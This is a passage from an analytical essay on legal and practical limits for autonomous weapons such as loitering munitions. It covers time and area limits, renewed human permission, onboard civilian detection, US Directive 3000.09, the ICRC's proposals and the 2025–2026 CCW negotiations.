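Requiring the commander to renew permission can also keep their knowledge up to date. Suppose a drone checks the farm track every 30 minutes, and the commander renews permission only if nobody is there. The average chance of civilians being present at the time of a strike is then about 2%, compared with 14% for an unbroken nine-hour search. This replaces one long search with a series of short ones, with a new judgment before each. It works only if someone checks the area each time. If an operator renews permission without checking, the renewal confirms only that the link works.

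The weapon also needs instructions for what to do when the link fails. If it switches to attacking autonomously, the enemy can remove human supervision by jamming the link, so the commander must judge every possible strike at launch, as with a weapon that has no abort. If it holds fire, the enemy can protect its radars by jamming. An attacker might accept autonomous attacks over open sea, where limits on area and time can provide most of the control, but near a town the weapon should hold fire.

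Holding fire still leaves an armed aircraft in the air. It could sensibly circle for a few minutes in case the link returns, then ditch in an empty place chosen before launch. That place needs a wide margin because the jammer may also have disrupted satellite navigation. The naval drone that blew up in Constanța after Ukraine lost contact with it shows what can happen otherwise. But if the link fails in the last seconds of a dive, five seconds after the operator approved the strike, carrying on may be safer than turning away towards ground that nobody has checked.

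A crew can also lose its link to a weapon that flies too far away. If the Harpy's communication range is 200 kilometres, a crew without a relay could not abort the attack or renew permission for it once the weapon was beyond that range.

### What a camera on the weapon could detect

An anti-radiation seeker cannot detect civilians beside a radar. A camera could show them, and recognition software has been able to find people in clear video for years. In a weapon with both sensors, such as the Mini Harpy, the anti-radiation seeker could find the target while software checked the camera's video and stopped the attack if civilians were near.

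There is little public evidence that fielded weapons can detect civilians and hold fire. IAI's current page for the Mini Harpy lists both seekers, an abort and an assessment of damage after the strike, but no function that holds fire when people appear. Rafael's description of the SPICE-250, as Sari summarises it, is about software that learns what targets look like. Software that can recognise a missile launcher does not necessarily detect the people next to it. Neither maker's account gives the test results a commander would need, such as how often the software misses a person at night, through smoke or from a steep dive.

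Detecting people is also easier than detecting civilians. A radar usually has soldiers in or beside it, so a weapon that held fire for any person would seldom attack. Programmers could make the weapon hold fire only for groups of more than five, to allow for a crew of that size. It would then hold fire for a column of refugees, but not for a farmer and two children standing beside a radar whose crew was inside.

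The ICRC argues that a person's legal status depends on context and can't be reduced to numbers in a target profile. Even a white flag is ambiguous, since the United States and Canada treat it as a request to negotiate, while France and Belgium treat it as a surrender. But software that only has to decide whether to hold fire does not need to settle this. It can break off the attack in either case, and breaking off by mistake loses the attacker a target but kills no one. Attackers must also treat doubtful cases as civilian, and Sari similarly argues that a machine can apply this rule by holding fire whenever its confidence falls below a set level.

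People inside buildings remain hard to detect. A better camera would not have revealed the refugees asleep at Korisa. Suppose software detects 90% of groups in the open but none under a roof or trees, and half the groups that visit the farm track are under such cover. It then detects 45% of groups overall. In a nine-hour search, the average chance of striking while civilians are present falls from 14% to just under 8%. If every group were in the open, it would fall to 1.4%.

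### Detecting civilians is not weighing their deaths

After the software detects civilians, a person or the weapon must still decide whether the strike would be proportionate. Sari describes three ways to handle this after activation. The weapon can send its pictures to a person, it can judge proportionality itself, or programmers can set it to abort at any sign of danger to civilians. Sending pictures to a person brings back the problems with communication links and human attention.

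A weapon that breaks off its attack at any sign of danger to civilians or their property doesn't have to judge how much civilian harm the target justifies. Sari thinks this would severely limit the weapon's usefulness, and that harm to civilian objects would be harder to avoid than harm to people. A weapon that had to avoid damaging any fence, barn or power line might never attack outside a desert. The enemy could also protect a radar by parking it beside a busy market, or even beside a few convincing dummies. Still, avoiding that judgment makes this the most promising use of onboard detection for an attacker who can accept missing some targets.

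Sari reports near-universal agreement that current AI systems cannot make the judgments that proportionality requires. This deserves some caution because, of the four works he cites, two date from 2016 and the newest from 2024, and AI has improved greatly since then. A more lasting obstacle is that the weapon may lack the information it needs. The value of destroying a radar may depend on whether bombers are about to pass it, and a camera over the target cannot show that. Headquarters could send the weapon this information, but only over a working link, and a person could often use that link to make the judgment instead.

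A commander could also do part of the weighing in advance. The instructions might allow a strike on one valuable type of radar until three in the morning if the camera shows no more than two people nearby besides the crew, and forbid any strike near bystanders after that. The commander would already have decided how much harm to accept, so the software would only have to count. SIPRI (2023) found that states seem to agree that people may use autonomous functions, within limits, to support and carry out parts of these legal judgments. But such instructions work only if the software can tell bystanders from crew and count them accurately. They also cannot cover reasons against a strike that the commander did not think of, such as a hospital that draws its power from the building next door.

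### Whether such a weapon still depends on its limits

Onboard detection makes the weapon respond to some changes that a fixed boundary ignores. A family's arrival would now affect what the weapon does, which would bring it closer to meeting Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking condition. But the weapon would respond only to facts that its camera can show. The camera couldn't show that a ceasefire had begun, or that the attacker's own troops had just captured a radar, unless the troops had marked it.

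The limits matter as much as before for changes that the camera misses. With half the visitors under cover, a one-hour search of the farm track without a camera carries an average risk of about 4%, while a nine-hour search with one carries almost twice that. Using the camera in a one-hour search lowers the risk to about 2%. A commander who extends the search because the weapon has a camera may therefore add more risk than the camera removes. If everyone stayed in the open, the nine-hour search with a camera would be safer than the one-hour search without one, so the commander needs to know how often people in the area are under cover.

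The software also has to stay the same after launch. The ICRC (2026) warns in a position paper that if machine learning changes how a weapon works after activation, the user may be unable to predict or explain what it does. Software that kept adjusting itself in flight might stop recognising people it had recognised in tests.

Adding a camera also means the commander has new limits to set. The ICRC expects users to understand how the time of day, the weather and enemy countermeasures affect a weapon's sensors. If the camera's software has been tested only in daylight over open country, the commander should not count on it at night or over a forest, even where the radar seeker works well.

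## How states have written the limits into rules

No treaty yet deals with autonomous weapons as a class. The US military has had a policy on them since 2012, the ICRC has been asking states for binding rules since 2021, and in September 2026 the states in the CCW agreed on elements of a possible instrument. The American policy, the ICRC's proposals and the CCW drafts all include limits on area and time. They differ on whether those limits support a person's judgment about an attack or replace it.

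### The American directive

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but neither version requires a person to approve each strike. The revision added a geographic limit to the original time limit, so a weapon must now complete its engagements within a time and an area "consistent with commander and operator intentions". If it cannot, it must end the engagement or get further input from its operator before continuing.

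If a commander intends a two-hour search, the weapon may not continue into a third hour unless an operator extends the search. A weapon without a working link can't receive an extension, so it must stop after two hours.

But the commander's intentions set the limits. If a commander wants a nine-hour search over 1,000 square kilometres, a weapon that stays within those limits meets the rule. The rule therefore supports the premise that weapons stay inside their limits, but it does not require limits narrow enough for anyone to foresee the strikes. That task falls to the law of armed conflict and to senior officials, who must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. They assess a type of weapon, often years before anyone launches it, so they cannot know who lives in a particular search area.

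The directive's limits carry out a commander's judgment but do not test whether it was good. The directive is also only a department's policy, so a later administration can rewrite it without asking other states.

### What the ICRC would add

In May 2021 the ICRC asked states to ban autonomous weapons that target people, as well as those whose effects nobody can adequately foresee. For all others, it proposed that states limit the types of target, for example to military objectives by nature, and the duration, area and scale of use. States would also limit the situations of use, for example to places without civilians, and require that people supervise the weapon effectively and be able to intervene and deactivate it in time.

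The ICRC wants limits on duration, area and scale partly so that people can exercise judgment and control over a specific attack. It also wants someone to supervise the weapon, so it does not treat these limits as sufficient. A Harpy confined to an empty desert for one hour would meet the restrictions on target type, area, time and situation, but in its autonomous mode it would not meet the requirement for supervision.

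The ICRC does not claim that existing law already demands all of this. At the expert group's last session, which began on 31 August 2026, it said that the law requires people to control the weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon itself directly, according to the automatic transcript in United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Someone who argues that limits are enough could accept that statement, but the ICRC's supervision requirement is harder to reconcile with their argument.

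### The CCW draft of December 2025

In 2023 the states in the CCW asked a group of governmental experts to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). That wording left open whether the result would be a treaty. The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, gathered proposals into a "rolling text" and kept revising it.

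GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), in its version of 18 December 2025, lists five measures by which states "should ensure" human judgement and control. Under the first, a human assesses the legal obligations, particularly the effects of the weapon's selecting and striking targets. Under the second, states should make sure that the people responsible can anticipate and control the weapon's effects, including by restricting "the types of targets, duration, geographical scope and the number of engagements". Here the limits clearly support judgement, because their purpose is to help those people foresee the effects.

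The third measure would prevent a weapon from significantly changing its own mission parameters without human intervention. This protects the other limits, because a limit that software can change after launch no longer reflects the commander's decision.

Under the fourth, states should ensure that people can deactivate the weapon in time "and/or" that it has a mechanism to destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself. The "and/or" weakens this requirement, because a weapon that nobody can recall would satisfy it if it had a timer to deactivate it. The draft therefore allows a limit to replace a person's response to new facts, although the ICRC holds that such a mechanism alone does not satisfy the duty to take precautions.

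The fifth measure would confine the weapon to "a defined perimeter" and to "military objects", to reduce the risk to civilians. The draft does not specify how large a perimeter may be, so a line around an entire province would count. But someone would still have to define one, which would rule out launching a loitering munition with only its fuel limiting where it can attack. "Military objects" is also vague. It could include a requisitioned lorry, but the ICRC takes it to mean military objectives by nature.

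| | Directive 3000.09 (2023) | ICRC's proposals | CCW draft, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area and time | As the commander intends | Limited, to allow judgment of a specific attack | Limited, to make effects foreseeable |
| Target type | Not confined to military objectives by nature | Military objectives by nature | "Military objects" |
| Attacks on people | Not banned | Banned | No specific ban |
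| After launch | Weapon stops or asks if it cannot keep to the limits | Human supervision and timely deactivation | Timely deactivation, a self-acting mechanism, or both |
| Force | Binds the US military | None | None |

The draft also prohibits states from using an autonomous weapon if its effects in attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires in the circumstances. This prohibition matters more than any of the five measures. A commander who set a small perimeter around an unfamiliar town could therefore still violate the prohibition.

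### What the experts dropped before September

In March 2026 Belgium warned delegations against a "consensus spree" of deleting paragraphs, according to the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom. The draft report the chair circulated on 7 July no longer limited the weapons to targets that are military objectives by nature. The ICRC objected in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) that this deletion, together with the lack of a ban on targeting people, significantly undermined the text.

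The perimeter clause was probably removed at the same time, since it was in the same sentence as the restriction to military objects and the July draft listed four measures, down from five in December. The ICRC proposed adding a ban on weapons triggered by the presence of people and a restriction to objects that are military objectives by nature. It didn't propose restoring the perimeter clause or confining the weapons to places without civilians. Yet the absence of civilians does more than either addition to make a judgment at launch reliable, because even a strike on an enemy radar can kill the people beside it.

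By the final session, the reference to the number of engagements had also been removed. Portugal, Ireland, Egypt and the ICRC asked the chair to restore it. The ICRC argued that the reference gave concrete guidance on what it means to limit the scale of an operation. A cap on engagements would also keep errors from multiplying when a commander launches several weapons at once.

Delegations argued longest about what a person must do once the weapon is in the air. One proposal would have required people to "retain the capacity to give effect to that judgment throughout the operation". Singapore replied that this implied constant human control, contradicted the idea of autonomy and was impossible for air defences, where a threat arrives within seconds. This is a good objection to a rule covering every weapon, but a weak one for a loitering munition that searches for hours, during which a person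 has plenty of time to intervene and much more can change.

Israel's position came closest to the argument for limits. It said that people can exercise judgment through system design, operational parameters, mission planning and the decision to activate, without supervising every stage. Canada accepted direct or indirect control, before or during an attack. Bangladesh worried that the word "indirectly" would let human involvement become remote or merely procedural.

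### The report of 4 September

The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026. It defines the weapons as a combination of components capable of identifying, selecting and engaging a target "without intervention by a human being operating the system", as quoted in Sari's *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). Sari argues that because the definition depends on capability, it could extend to sensors and other equipment that merely might contribute to a strike.

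According to a United Nations transcript of that day's meeting, the chair also recorded an understanding that distinguishes between planners choosing a "specific group of targets", such as a particular formation, and planners setting a category within which the weapon picks the objects. Under this understanding, setting a category does not take a weapon outside the definition. By this reasoning, choosing "enemy air-defence radars" for the Harpy to attack is not the same as choosing the targets, however small the area. The British attack near Sebha in 2011 would probably count as choosing a specific group, because NATO had already found the vehicles. But Brimstone can also search for vehicles nobody has found, so a definition based on what a weapon can do is hard to apply to such cases.

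Under the understanding, setting limits does not amount to selecting the target. This doesn't rule out the defenders' main claim, that a person can lawfully judge a whole category in advance. The report seems to allow this, since Italy later described human judgment and control under it as "exercised directly or indirectly".

Delegations' statements do not establish how the adopted text words the limits on area and duration. None indicates that anyone restored the perimeter clause, and several complain about further cuts. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of the preparatory meeting a week later, Austria said that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes "at last minute" and that important paragraphs had been removed. Panama regretted the loss of some of the practical guidance on how to apply human judgment and control.

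France noted, more specifically, that the adopted text does not restrict a weapon from changing its own mission parameters. Türkiye was still commenting on a paragraph about mission parameters a few hours before the adoption, so the experts may have dropped the restriction that evening. If so, they removed a safeguard against software that alters the limits a commander has set.

In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch regretted that the report did not reflect all the progress the group had made, but considered it a sufficient basis for negotiations.

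### Whether "must" creates duties

Some paragraphs of the text use "must", and Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that the word only reflects obligations a state already has. Türkiye is not a party to Additional Protocol I, so it did not want the text to bind it to the Protocol's rules. It added that the references to control and human judgment set no new standard and do not require constant direct control.

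Türkiye gave examples of paragraphs that use "must", and paragraph 36 was not among them. In the July draft, that paragraph covered human judgement and the measures for exercising it. Türkiye did not mean its list to be complete, so the omission is only weak evidence that the measures had weaker wording.

The dispute was also about whether all the measures should be required. Bangladesh objected that phrases such as "can limit" and "include inter alia" would make essential safeguards optional. The ICRC told those who wanted looser wording that the text already required only that users be able to impose the limits, and it said that all the measures should apply to every autonomous weapon. Canada saw the measures as neither existing nor cumulative obligations, because different circumstances call for different measures.

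Canada is right that a weapon defending a ship and one searching a valley need different limits, but a state could still have a duty to set some limit on each. If limits are optional, a commander may rely on judgment at launch without setting the limits that make such judgment possible.

The United States had previously resisted a general standard, preferring to spell out existing rules and the measures that help apply them. In 2025 it said that "context-appropriate human judgment and control" was a new term and not a requirement of the law of armed conflict, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. After the adoption it praised the paragraphs on control and human judgment as a critical advance. The reversal is smaller than it seems, because the experts had changed the order to "control and human judgment". Israel had argued that the old phrase encouraged people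 to read it as requiring continuous control.

Panama pointed out that the elements are not binding, whichever verb they use. It also insisted that they must not be read as weakening existing prohibitions on indiscriminate attacks.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

The experts recommended that the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, due in Geneva that November, endorse the elements and decide on further work. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted to go straight to a treaty, and proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027 (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). The Peruvian ambassador Elmer Schialer, who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed 15 days in each of two years and a draft protocol by 2028.

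Russia had told the preparatory meeting that it saw no convincing arguments for new restrictions or prohibitions. It accepts that human control is important, but would let each state choose its form. A state could then rely solely on limits on where and how long a weapon may attack, or set very loose ones. The United States asked for a mandate of several years, with subgroups of experts and more work on how existing rules apply.

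The conference ended on 21 November with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, but no commitment to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the lack of a commitment to American and Russian opposition. The CCW decides by consensus, so either country alone could have blocked a stronger mandate.

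Most states wanted more. Halfway through the week, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 in favour of a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). The coalition called the outcome a "watered-down mandate", and Beatrice Fihn of the advocacy group Lex International complained of "pushing the can down the road for two more years". Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a significant achievement but conceded that one could see the glass as half empty.

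For now, any duty to keep an autonomous weapon's search short or its area small has to come from the general law of armed conflict or from a state's own policy, although the word "elaborate" does not rule out a treaty.

### Hours and square kilometres

None of these texts sets a maximum number of hours or square kilometres. The ICRC pointed this out about the CCW measures when defending them as already general. States could set such figures, since the CCW's rules on scattered mines contain deadlines in days and maximum failure rates.

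A numerical limit would be easier to enforce than a phrase such as "adequately anticipated". If a commander sent a Harpy over a town for nine hours and claimed to have foreseen the effects, an investigator would have to reconstruct what the commander knew. With a legal maximum of one hour, the weapon's settings would be enough to show a violation. Engineers could also build the maximum into the software. The gradual loosening of the law that Moyes fears would also be harder with a fixed number.

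A single maximum search area is hard to set because, in the earlier example, the permissible area was about 100,000 times as large at sea as in a city. A maximum strict enough for the city would forbid almost every use at sea, while one loose enough for the sea would give no protection in the city and might do harm if commanders treated anything below it as permitted.

States could set separate numerical limits for sea, desert and towns, but they would then have to agree on where a town ends and which limits apply to a desert road full of refugees.

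Commanders could also evade a limit on each weapon by launching several at once. Eight Harpies with adjoining areas of 100 square kilometres would search 800 square kilometres after a single human decision. To prevent this, the rule would have to limit the total area covered by each decision. A crew could evade a time limit in a similar way by programming nine successive one-hour launches at dawn and leaving.

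Other states would find such a rule hard to verify, because they cannot see a weapon's settings. They could more easily check its endurance, but a limit on endurance would also restrict the Harop, even though its operator approves every strike.

Numerical standards would suit the reliability of the limits better than the amount of area or time they allow. A treaty could require, for instance, that no more than one timer in 1,000 fail to end a search on time. That standard would work equally well at sea and in a city, and engineers could test thousands of timers on the ground without launching a weapon. A similar standard for how often weapons stray outside their boundaries would be harder to test, because a weapon's navigation depends on how heavily the enemy jams it.

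States could also let commanders set the limits but require them to record their decisions. Before each launch, the commander would write down the area, the hours, the maximum number of strikes and the time of the last observation, with reasons. Commanders would then have to choose a time limit instead of letting the weapon operate until its fuel ran out, and investigators could compare the record with what happened. A commander could still write "nine hours" for a crowded town, so states would still need the prohibition on using weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit.
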